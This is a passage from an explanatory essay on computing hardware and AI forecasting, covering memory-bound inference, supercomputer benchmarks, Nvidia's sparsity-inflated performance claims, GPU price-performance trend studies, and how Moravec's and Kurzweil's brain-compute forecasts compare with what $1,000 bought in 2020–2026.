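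With a model of ten billion parameters, the card has to read 20 gigabytes per token, which takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take only a quarter of a millisecond at peak speed. So the card can produce at most 50 tokens per second, and a card with ten times as many arithmetic units but the same memory bandwidth would be no faster.

Serving many users at once brings the card closer to its peak, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With ten users, it does ten operations per byte and reaches 12% of the peak. It reaches the full peak at 83 operations per byte, or 83 users. Beyond that, adding users only divides the same total computation among more people.

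In practice the gain is smaller, because the card also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation. As it holds more of these records, reading the parameters becomes a smaller part of the total reading. In the example, a card with 24 gigabytes of memory has only 4 left for all the conversations. The percentage of peak used also depends on which peak is chosen. The RTX 4090 has special units for multiplying matrices, which can do about 1.65 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The single user gets 0.6% of that peak, and the card would need about 165 users to keep those units busy.

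A single user can also get more operations per byte. When a model reads a long question, all the words are available from the start, so it can process them together. When it writes, a method that needs less computation can guess the next few tokens, and the model then checks all of them with one reading of its parameters. Each correct guess saves a reading, and the only waste from wrong guesses is arithmetic, which the card has to spare.

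### Communication between chips

A model that is too large for one chip has to run on several, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020, reads its own memory at about 2,000 gigabytes per second, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at up to 600 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own links and 64 over a standard connection. For most purposes, ten chips of 10^13 FLOP/s each therefore deliver less than 10^14 FLOP/s together. Moravec had encountered the same problem with the Connection Machine.

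In a small-scale test, NVIDIA linked two DGX Sparks, desktop computers for AI developers that cost about $4,000 each, and ran Qwen3 235B, a model that uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. At four bits per parameter, generating a token requires reading about 11 gigabytes. Each Spark reads 273 gigabytes per second, so the pair could produce about 50 tokens per second if they shared the work perfectly. They produced 11.73 tokens per second, a little under a quarter of that rate.

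Communication explains only part of this loss, since a single Spark doesn't reach its limit either. In *I am EXTREMely disappointed with the current state of DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user got 69.6 tokens per second from a smaller model, 38% of the possible 182. The models and software differed, so the drop from 38% to 24% is only a rough measure of the loss from linking the machines.

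### Sparse and irregular work

Supercomputers provide the clearest measurements of how much speed depends on the task. Operators of the largest machines run two standard tests. LINPACK, which decides the order of the TOP500 list, solves a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every number is non-zero and the program uses each one many times. HPCG solves a sparse system, in which almost all the numbers are zero and the program stores only the rest. The program fetches each non-zero number together with its position, about 12 bytes, and does only two operations with it, so its arithmetic intensity is about one sixth of an operation per byte. Many scientific simulations resemble HPCG more than LINPACK.

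These are the results for two machines in June 2025, in FLOP/s:

| Machine | Peak | LINPACK | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (United States) | 2.75 × 10^18 | 1.74 × 10^18 (63% of peak) | 1.74 × 10^16 (0.6%) |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 5.4 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^17 (82%) | 1.6 × 10^16 (3%) |

El Capitan has five times Fugaku's peak, but it is only 9% faster on HPCG. Even LINPACK results fall well short of peak, though LINPACK suits the hardware about as well as any real program does. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, notes that the theoretical peak on the TOP500 list is sometimes more than twice the LINPACK result.

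A third test, Graph500, does almost no arithmetic and, unlike HPCG, reads its data in an unpredictable order. The program starts at one point of a very large network and visits all the others by following the links between them. The score is the number of links it follows per second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). Each link can lead to data anywhere in the machine, so the score mainly measures communication.

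AI Impacts saw that traversed edges per second (TEPS) suits the brain, where signals travel between neurons along a huge number of connections. In 2015 it counted each synapse as an edge and each signal crossing it as one traversal. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second at each, which gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Kurzweil had also multiplied connections by a rate, but his 200 calculations per second at each connection is 100 to 2,000 times AI Impacts' signal rate.

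The best Graph500 result at the time was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. Ten years later, in November 2025, Nvidia reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS from a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips. By this measure, the cluster is equivalent to between 0.6 and 23 brains. Its peak performance on 16-bit numbers is about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equivalent to 80,000 brains by Moravec's estimate. How hardware compares with the brain therefore depends mostly on whether one measures arithmetic or communication.

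Neither number is enough to determine what a brain-like program would need. Graph500 is close to the worst case because its links are random. Most of the brain's connections are short, so a program could keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip. It could also send a chip one message for a signal that reaches hundreds of synapses on that chip. TEPS also counts signals, which Moravec had rejected as a measure of computation. If machine intelligence comes from networks of dense multiplications, as it has so far, the brain's signal traffic may be largely irrelevant. But peak FLOP/s is the wrong measure for anyone who wants to imitate the brain neuron by neuron.

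AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s. In a small sample of computers, it found a little under two billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s, which puts the brain at roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The conversion assumes that the brain has the same balance of arithmetic and communication as a supercomputer, and there is little reason to think it does.

### How the advertised peak changed its meaning

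The RTX 5090's peak of 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s is for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises the card at 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, which is 32 times higher. A factor of 16 comes from using the matrix units with 4-bit numbers, and the other factor of two comes from assuming that half the numbers are zero.

A 4-bit number has sixteen possible codes. In Nvidia's format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, and every block of sixteen numbers shares a multiplier that scales them all. Circuits for such numbers are small, so a chip can hold many of them, and the numbers take up less memory.

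The assumed zeros are known as 2:4 sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the hardware can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. To benefit, a developer has to force half of a model's parameters to zero in this pattern without damaging the model. (HPCG's zeros don't help here, because they are far more numerous and don't follow the pattern.)

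The change in meaning inflates comparisons between generations. Nvidia advertised the RTX 4090 at 1,321 AI TOPS, so the RTX 5090 appears to be 2.5 times as fast, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is only 1.27 times as fast. The remaining factor of two comes from Nvidia quoting the older card's speed for 8-bit numbers and the newer card's for 4-bit numbers. A plot of advertised figures per dollar over time will therefore show a steeper trend than a plot of the hardware's speed per dollar at any fixed precision.

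Using fewer bits can still bring a real gain. Many language models work acceptably with 4-bit parameters, although *FP4 on DGX Spark*, another forum thread, reports a noticeable loss of quality in mathematics. It also calculates that a Spark running a model that uses three billion parameters at a time could produce at most 45.5 tokens per second for one user with 16-bit parameters, 91 with 8-bit ones and 182 with 4-bit ones. Memory speed is the limit in each case, so all of the improvement comes from reading fewer bytes and none from the faster arithmetic.

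### The dispute over the DGX Spark

NVIDIA advertises the Spark with "Up to 1 PFLOP FP4", which is 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA notes in a footnote that this figure is theoretical and uses sparsity. The Spark is far slower on wider numbers. The table's 64-bit figure comes from an owner's test in *DGX Spark FP64 performance?*, the 32-bit figure from the computer seller Exxact, and the 4-bit figures from measurements in the thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* (GB10 is the Spark's chip).

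| Type of number | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.48 |
| 32-bit | 31 |
| 4-bit | 511 |
| 4-bit, half of them zero | 1,014 to 1,022 |

A buyer could easily mistake "1 petaflop" for a measure of 64-bit performance, which supercomputer rankings use. The Spark's 64-bit performance is about 1/2,000 of that figure.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD swoops in to help as John Carmack slams Nvidia's $4,000 DGX* (2025) quotes an October 2025 post in which John Carmack, a game programmer and former technology chief of the virtual-reality company Oculus, complained about his Spark. He wrote that the machine drew only 100 watts of its rated 240 and seemed to deliver about half the promised performance. He also mentioned a report of a Spark restarting by itself during a long run. Nvidia's specification gives no speed for the 16-bit numbers Carmack used, so he inferred one by halving the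 petaflop once for the zeros and twice more for the step from 4 to 16 bits. This gave 125 trillion operations per second, but he got only about 60 trillion.

The complaint about power was partly a misunderstanding. Nvidia's *DGX Spark Power Clarification* explains that 240 watts is the peak for the whole computer. The chip, including its CPU, accounts for 140 watts, and the network adapter, disk and attached devices account for the rest. Nvidia's monitoring program also shows only the GPU's consumption. Tom's Hardware reported that another tester's Spark drew just under 200 watts with the whole chip under load.

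Owners later confirmed that Nvidia's petaflop figure is accurate as a peak. One of them, the writer of the thread on the chip's peak, tested it with a program that keeps all its data inside the processor instead of in main memory. The program reached 511 trillion operations per second, and twice that with the zeros. Other owners ran it on their own machines and got between 973 and 1,008 trillion with the zeros. When the same writer multiplied large matrices stored in main memory, which is closer to what an AI program does, the best result was about 375 trillion, or 37% of the advertised number.

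It is still unclear whether Carmack got less performance than he should have. In *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, a user's test program measured 213 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, well above the 125 trillion Carmack expected. But if the Spark's 16-bit peak were a sixteenth of its advertised figure, as on the RTX 5090, it would be about 62 trillion, and Carmack would have been getting nearly all of it. The measurement and this estimate can't both be right. Nvidia could have prevented the argument by publishing a 16-bit figure.

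These peaks matter little to a single user generating text. One Spark owner reported 100 to 120 tokens per second from a model that uses three billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, 120 tokens per second takes 0.72 trillion operations per second, or 0.14% of the chip's 4-bit peak without the speedup from skipping zeros. The Spark would have to process about 450 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

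### Utilisation in large training runs

Training uses a much larger share of the hardware's peak speed than a conversation with one user does. A training program processes thousands or millions of tokens together, so it does many operations with each parameter it fetches from memory, and most of the work is dense matrix multiplication. The main difficulty is that thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step.

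Developers measure utilisation by calculating how many operations the model needs in principle, at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak performance in the same time. Operations repeated to save memory don't count. Well-tuned training runs typically reach 35% to 50%, while poorly tuned ones may get only 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100 chips. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 39% for its V3 model on 2,048 chips. CoreWeave, which rents out such hardware and so has an interest in reporting a high number, claims more than 50%.

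These percentages also depend on the choice of peak. DeepSeek's chips each did about 385 trillion useful operations per second, which is 39% of their peak for 16-bit numbers. But the company did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation is under 20% of that peak. The largest figure in the chip's specification also assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. A forecaster who multiplied that figure by the number of chips and the length of the run would overestimate the useful computation about tenfold.

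## 2009 to 2026: measured prices against the forecasts

Ten years after setting his $1,000 threshold, Moravec checked home computers against it in *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008; online 2009). He kept the requirement at 100 million MIPS, rounded up from a new calculation of 75 million. Apple's $1,099 MacBook ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so home computers were still 10,000 times too slow. He expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years, which moved the date from the 2020s to between 2028 and 2038.

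He had also estimated two or three decades in about 1999, when he put the gap at a factor of a million. Closing that gap in that time would require computing per dollar to double every 12 to 18 months. The new forecast requires a doubling only every 18 to 27 months, so he was now assuming slower progress.

Laptop prices support the slower pace. The original version of *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) cited a $1,600 iBook with more than 500 MIPS. From the iBook to the MacBook, MIPS per dollar grew about 29-fold in eight or nine years, doubling roughly every 21 months. At that rate, the remaining 13.3 doublings would take 23 years, until about 2031.

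Grace thought Moravec had lengthened his forecast because he believed cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but she knew of no evidence that they had. Moravec probably meant only that researchers had stopped using progress to buy cheaper machines of the same speed, which they had done until 1990.

### Measuring the trend

Published measurements of the doubling time range from about one year to five, mostly because the studies covered different years, used different prices and counted different kinds of operation.

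Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the longest series, comparing 253 devices by how fast they completed standard tasks and what those tasks cost. His unit of computing power was that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. He had to change the tasks to suit the machines, using addition times for mechanical calculators, formulas that combined speed with memory for early computers, and test programs for modern ones. By his estimate, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation. The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, which is only five and a half doublings out of more than forty.

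In the 2001 draft, Nordhaus estimated that growth averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which is a doubling every 19 months. His measure is closer to useful computation than a chip's peak performance is, because he timed tasks where he could.

AI Impacts found a faster pace for the quarter-century before 2015, a tenfold gain about every four years, or a doubling every 14 months. It compared four earlier compilations, which agreed well for recent decades. But two relied on Moravec's data, and a third was a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware in each year. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the list's 2015 entry but couldn't, because every price it found was more than ten times higher.

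In 2017 AI Impacts examined whether that pace had continued by looking at graphics cards, which had become much cheaper per operation than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented machines. Using launch prices and peak 32-bit performance from Wikipedia, it estimated a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. It also estimated a tenfold gain every 12 years using scores from Passmark, which publishes hardware tests, and card prices from old copies of Passmark's web page. Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown must have come earlier, unless it partly reflects the switch to different measures.

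AI Impacts warned that the 2017 study probably still contained errors. The calculations had repeatedly given unbelievable results, which prompted searches for mistakes, but errors that produced believable results would have been easier to miss.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) separated launch prices from street prices, which are what shops were charging at a given time. The street data covered 38,138 prices for 352 cards from 2011 to early 2020. AI Impacts removed the cheapest 5% as probable errors or one-off bargains and tracked the best remaining price for performance. At street prices, the price of 32-bit performance fell at a rate of tenfold in about 17 years, compared with 12.5 years at launch prices. The rates differed partly because the launch prices covered a longer period. Another likely reason is that shops were already discounting older cards in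 2011, so street prices started lower and had less room to fall.

How fast prices fell depended more on the type of operation than on the type of price. At street prices, the cost of 16-bit performance fell tenfold in about 10 years, while the cost of 16-bit multiply-adds, the main operation in neural networks, fell tenfold in about five. AI Impacts suspected that manufacturers were giving more of each chip to 16-bit circuits, and gains from that end once those circuits take up the whole chip.

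Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, used a larger set of 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. Peak 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 cards that AI researchers had used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but this may only mean that laboratories had begun to buy better cards. For the best-value card in each month, it was 2.95 years. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time under two years or over three was implausible. It also concluded that "Huang's law", a claim by the head of Nvidia that graphics chips improve 25-fold every five years, did not describe the whole period.

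AI Impacts and Epoch AI disagree less than Epoch AI's comparison suggests. Epoch AI lists AI Impacts' doubling time for 32-bit performance per dollar as 4.4 years, which seems to be a mistake. AI Impacts found that launch prices per operation fell by 17% a year, so a dollar bought 1 ÷ 0.83, or 1.20, times as much performance each year, which doubles in 3.7 years. Treating the 17% fall in price as a 17% rise in performance per dollar gives 4.4 years, and the same mistake would explain Epoch AI's other two entries for the study. The remaining difference between 3.7 years and Epoch AI's own 2.95 could easily come from the choice of cards and years.

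Epoch AI's newest series covers data-centre chips. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The average covers the chips that companies bought, at estimated purchase prices. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a change in precision alone doesn't count as progress.

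| Series | Years | Price | Measure of speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | Cost of computing | Standard tasks | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts, four compilations | About 1990–2015 | Mixed | MIPS and FLOP/s | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | About 2007–2017 | Launch | 32-bit peak | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 2011–2017 | Street | Passmark test | 3.7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2007–2020 | Launch | 32-bit peak | 3.8 years |
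| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2011–2020 | Street | 32-bit peak | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | To 2020 | Street | 16-bit multiply-add peak | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 cards | 2006–2021 | One price per card | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, data-centre chips | 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price | Peak × bits | 1.7 years |

Six of these nine series measure chips' theoretical performance. Memory size and bandwidth improved more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.5 years in Nvidia's data-centre chips, so programs limited by memory gained less than the table suggests.

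Progress at any of the 32-bit rates is much slower than the forecasters assumed. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other new technologies, suggested in a discussion of Moravec's revised article that an AI costing $1 million in 2020 would cost $1,000 in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. That requires performance per dollar to double every year. If it doubles every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows 17-fold in ten years, and the million-dollar machine would still cost about $60,000 in 2030.

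### The jump from processors to graphics cards

Even so, $1,000 of hardware came close to Moravec's target in the 2020s, because buyers could do arithmetic on graphics cards instead of ordinary processors. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) publishes Epoch AI's data on the peak 32-bit performance and purchase price, in 2024 dollars, of graphics cards used in AI. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts the same data. A dollar bought roughly 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s with Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280 in 2008 and over 5 × 10^10 with AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX in 2022.

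In 2008, $1,000 of graphics cards had a peak of about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. The same money spent on Moravec's MacBook bought about 9 × 10^9 instructions per second, a factor of about 55 less. The comparison is rough because it sets a card's peak against a complete laptop. At Epoch AI's rate, a 55-fold gain takes 14 years.

The jump happened only once. With a doubling every 2.46 years, price-performance would reach Moravec's target in about 2041 starting from the MacBook in 2008, or in about 2027 starting from the GTX 280. Moravec had expected the advantage of such special hardware to be short-lived. Kurzweil had expected a lasting hundredfold saving from it, which was the better guess.

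### What a brain cost per hour in 2015

In April 2015 Grace combined AI Impacts' hardware prices with several estimates of what a brain needs. For Moravec's estimate, the calculation goes as follows:

- Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted a formula to past computers: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. For 100 million MIPS, it gives 3 × 10^7 million FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.
- Hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, so the whole machine would cost about $90,000.
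- Three years of continuous use is about 26,000 hours. One FLOP/s for one hour therefore costs about $10^-13.
- The machine costs 3 × 10^13 × 10^-13, or $3 an hour.

Grace estimated that hardware on Moravec's scale became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Her date is early because she expected somebody to build such a machine once it cost $1 million, whereas Moravec was waiting for the price to reach $1,000. Over three years of 40-hour weeks, $1,000 works out to about 16 cents per hour of work.

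The other requirements gave far higher costs. Grace assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. The last column instead uses the rate AI Impacts later found in Passmark's data, a tenfold fall every 12 years.

| Requirement | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | $100 an hour, at Grace's pace | At the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 | Before 2015 |
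| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2051 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical model | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2099 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2135 |

Grace described the dates as a half-century haze that the world had already entered. With prices falling more slowly, that period lasts well over a century.

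### If the hardware arrives and nothing happens

Grace drew a conclusion from this that doesn't depend on the exact dates. If hardware matters most, so that anyone with a fast enough machine can get human-level AI with a modest software effort, then human-level AI should appear soon after the hardware becomes affordable. If years pass and it doesn't, that view becomes less likely, and people have reason to expect a longer wait than the early arrival of the hardware had suggested.

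How much less likely it becomes that hardware is decisive depends on how sure we are that the hardware has arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that hardware is decisive. If it is, human-level AI has an 80% chance of appearing within five years of the hardware, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. The chance of five years passing without human-level AI is therefore 20% if hardware is decisive and 90% if it isn't. If those five years do pass without it, the chance that hardware is decisive falls from 50% to 18%.

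Now suppose the same person thinks Moravec's figure has only a 50% chance of being high enough, and that human-level AI has a 10% chance of appearing in those years if the figure is too low. Then the probability of no human-level AI in those years was 55% even if hardware is decisive (half of 20% plus half of 90%), and the chance that hardware is decisive falls only to 38%. The five years are evidence partly against the importance of hardware and partly against Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Because estimates of the required compute spanned eleven orders of magnitude, Grace could say very little in 2015, and she regarded her post as a preview.

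The inference also assumes that somebody seriously tried to build a mind on such hardware. Many laboratories could afford a $90,000 machine, but they could have owned one without making that attempt.

Moravec had proposed a more informative test in 2008. He thought robots should match one animal after another as computers got faster. If he was wrong, researchers would eventually find particular skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power for a whole brain. Because the test involves many animals, it can begin long before anyone has human-scale hardware.

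By that standard the early results were poor. Moravec estimated that a lizard's mind was equivalent to 20,000 MIPS, and he expected robots with such minds to be doing almost any simple chore by perhaps 2010. Some expensive desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS when he wrote, but no such robot appeared in 2010. Either the software was missing or a lizard's mind needs more computation than he thought. Robots also need sensors and motors that a shop or household can afford, so the delay can't be attributed to computing alone.

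### What $1,000 bought in 2020 and 2026

The forecasts for about 2020 can be compared with products on sale. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699. Its specification lists 8,704 arithmetic units at 1.71 GHz, which gives a peak of 2.98 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. At the lowest precision it advertised, 4-bit whole numbers, Nvidia listed 9.52 × 10^14 operations per second, assuming half of the numbers are zero. The RTX 5080 of January 2025 has a list price of $999, a 32-bit peak of 5.63 × 10^13 FLOP/s and, on the same assumption about zeros, a 4-bit rate of 1.80 × 10^15 operations per second.

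Street prices in 2026 were much higher. According to PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026), the cheapest RTX 5080 in American shops cost $1,268 in January. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found the entry-level RTX 5050 at $420 in October, against a list price of $249. Nvidia's specification lists that card at 1.32 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits and 4.21 × 10^14 at 4 bits.

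The table shows each card's performance per $1,000, not adjusted for inflation, and compares it with Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second and Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second.

| Card, price and date | Type of number | Operations per second for $1,000 | Moravec's 10^14 | Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, $699, September 2020 | 32-bit | 4.3 × 10^13 | Missed (43%) | Missed (0.4%) |
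| RTX 3080, $699, September 2020 | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^15 | Met 14 times over | Missed (14%) |
| RTX 5080, $999, January 2025 | 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | Missed (56%) | Missed (0.6%) |
| RTX 5080, $999, January 2025 | 4-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | Met 18 times over | Missed (18%) |
| RTX 5080, $1,268, January 2026 | 32-bit | 4.4 × 10^13 | Missed (44%) | Missed (0.4%) |
| RTX 5080, $1,268, January 2026 | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^15 | Met 14 times over | Missed (14%) |
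| RTX 5050, $420, October 2026 | 32-bit | 3.1 × 10^13 | Missed (31%) | Missed (0.3%) |
| RTX 5050, $420, October 2026 | 4-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 | Met 10 times over | Missed (10%) |

The 32-bit row is the fairer comparison for Moravec. His example of a typical instruction was adding two 10-digit numbers, which takes 34 bits, so a 4-bit operation is much less work than he had in mind. In the 32-bit row, $1,000 bought a little under half of his target in 2020, which is very close for a 22-year extrapolation. Converting his instructions into FLOP/s with Grace's formula lowers the target to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which every row meets.

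Kurzweil counted simple operations at the connections of a neural network, which suit low-precision arithmetic. Even at 4 bits, $1,000 in 2020 bought only a seventh of his target of 10^16 operations per second. At 32 bits, it bought 1/235 of the target. Closing the 32-bit gap would take almost eight doublings. At Epoch AI's estimate of one doubling every 2.46 years, $1,000 would reach his target in about 2040 instead of about 2020.

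These comparisons favor both forecasts. They leave out the price of the rest of the computer, use peak speeds, and at 4 bits count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Excluding the skipped operations would halve every 4-bit figure. On those rows, Moravec's forecast would still be comfortably met, and Kurzweil's would be missed by a wider margin.

In October 2026, $1,000 bought about the same peak 32-bit performance as in 2017. The best launch price that AI Impacts could find for 2017 was $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, in 2019 dollars, or about 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000. Nobody had found a better price by early 2020, though AI Impacts offered a $20 bounty for one. At American shop prices in October 2026, the RTX 5050, the last card in the table, gives slightly less for $1,000. The dollar had lost value since 2017, so performance per dollar improved somewhat after inflation.

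### How much further chips can go

Any extrapolation to 10^16 at 32 bits also has to account for a physical limit on transistor size. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when graphics chips will stop improving if transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. The model uses data on 1,948 chips from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel, explain almost all of the progress in that period.

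Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors per core, but only up to a point. The design with the fewest in the data used about 600,000 transistors per core, and AI chips used at least 2.4 million. In the model's median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s at 32 bits.

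The RTX 5090 reached the bottom of that range in January 2025. One final chip would be enough for Moravec's 10^14, but it is uncertain whether it would ever sell for $1,000. Kurzweil's 10^16 would take 10 to 100 final chips, so each would have to cost $10 to $100.

Epoch AI also converts the limit to 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. That figure seems not to have been divided by the chip's price. A chip with 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 10^22 FLOP in three years of continuous use, so if it costs $1,000, a dollar buys about 10^19 FLOP.

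The model excludes the matrix units that perform most AI computation, and it doesn't allow for stacking circuits in three dimensions, which Kurzweil had relied on. It could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the old pace until they hit the limit, and it has no separate limit for heat. Other forecasts from the same period were similar. An industry roadmap projected that shrinking would level off around 2028, and Intel expected chips with 10^15 FLOP/s by about 2030. These limits apply to one way of making chips, and we can infer little from them about machines that compute in some other way.

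### Data centres and the price of a home computer

By 2026 the price of computing depended heavily on who was buying, and for companies that build data centres it was falling fast. Epoch AI compared two Nvidia data-centre chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, which first shipped in volume in 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much and delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.7 years, the same rate as in Epoch AI's quarterly series.

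In the quarterly series, price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the following year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, equivalent to 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is nearly Moravec's target, but $1,000 covers only about a thirtieth of a chip, and the chip's price excludes the server. Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves at what they cost to make, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

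Home buyers, by contrast, faced rising prices. Late in 2025 many graphics cards were selling below their list prices. In November an RTX 5080 cost $990, according to PC Gamer, and by January the cheapest one cost 28% more. The 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti rose from $400 to $450 and the RTX 5070 Ti from $745 to $829. Cards with less memory rose less. Kundu (2025), in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*, reported that most versions of Nvidia's top card were selling for $2,500 to $3,500, against a launch price of $1,999. The $5,000 in the title came from unnamed industry sources.

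Some of the most alarming prices were for premium versions of a card, which always cost more. Geo News' *Nvidia RTX 5000 GPU shortage worsens due to RAM crisis* (2026) mentions an RTX 5080 at $1,599 and an RTX 5090 that had risen from $3,610 to $4,209. The Geek's *Цены на RTX 5080 в США пробили $2000* (2026) gives a summer price of $2,099 for an RTX 5080, also for a premium version.

TechSpot avoids this problem by recording the lowest price at which each card is in stock in ten countries. On that measure, graphics card prices rose 35% in the three months before November 2026. The RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month, which TechSpot called an outlier. The card cost 41% more than its list price on average across the ten countries, and 68% more in the United States.

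At Epoch AI's rate of improvement for graphics cards, a 35% price rise offsets about 13 months of progress, and a price 68% above list offsets almost two years.

The main cause was a shortage of memory. AI data centres need huge amounts of it, and manufacturers moved production towards them. Vjestica noted in *Nvidia RTX 5090 could cost $5000 soon* that Crucial, a well-known brand of memory for home computers, was giving up consumer products. It is less certain how quickly the shortage affected graphics card prices. Kundu summarised reports that the first increases did not come from the cost of graphics memory, because manufacturers had fixed those prices by contract before the shortage. But Asus blamed volatile memory prices when it told shops about its own increases. By the summer, according to The Geek, memory makers were raising the price of graphics memory too, and Nvidia was preparing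 its third increase of the year. Most of these explanations come from unnamed industry sources, so they are harder to verify than the shop prices.

Cryptocurrency miners also drove up graphics card prices in 2017, but that spike made little difference to the long-run trend. AI Impacts measured a tenfold fall in about 17 years with the spike included and about 16 without it. PC Gamer expected the memory shortage to last into 2027. If the shortage then ends as the mining boom did, a forecast of what $1,000 will buy will be off by a year or two. The error could be much larger if data centres keep outbidding households for memory, because a forecaster would then need separate price trends for the two kinds of buyer.

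## 2018 to 2026: from the cost of running a brain to the cost of training a model

A graphics card that reaches Moravec's target still needs a program. Since 2012 the most successful way to get one has been to train a neural network, which takes far more computation than running the finished network. So forecasters began to estimate when a laboratory could afford to train a machine intelligence, instead of when a household could afford to run one.

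### Training compute outgrows the price of chips

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) did much to shift the question from how much computation it takes to run a brain to how much it takes to train a model. It found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. The computation doubled every 3.4 months, while doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase.

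OpenAI estimated total training compute either by counting a network's operations or from the number of chips and the length of the run. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming cards for five to six days. Each card had a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilisation of 33% the run used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations gives a similar total of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

Most of the growth came from using more chips. In one later project, researchers ran 800 chips for 28 days to test 12,800 network designs. Each chip's peak speed was 2.7 times that of an AlexNet card, and the project used about 2,000 times as many chip-days, for a 5,400-fold increase in compute. OpenAI likewise attributed the overall trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

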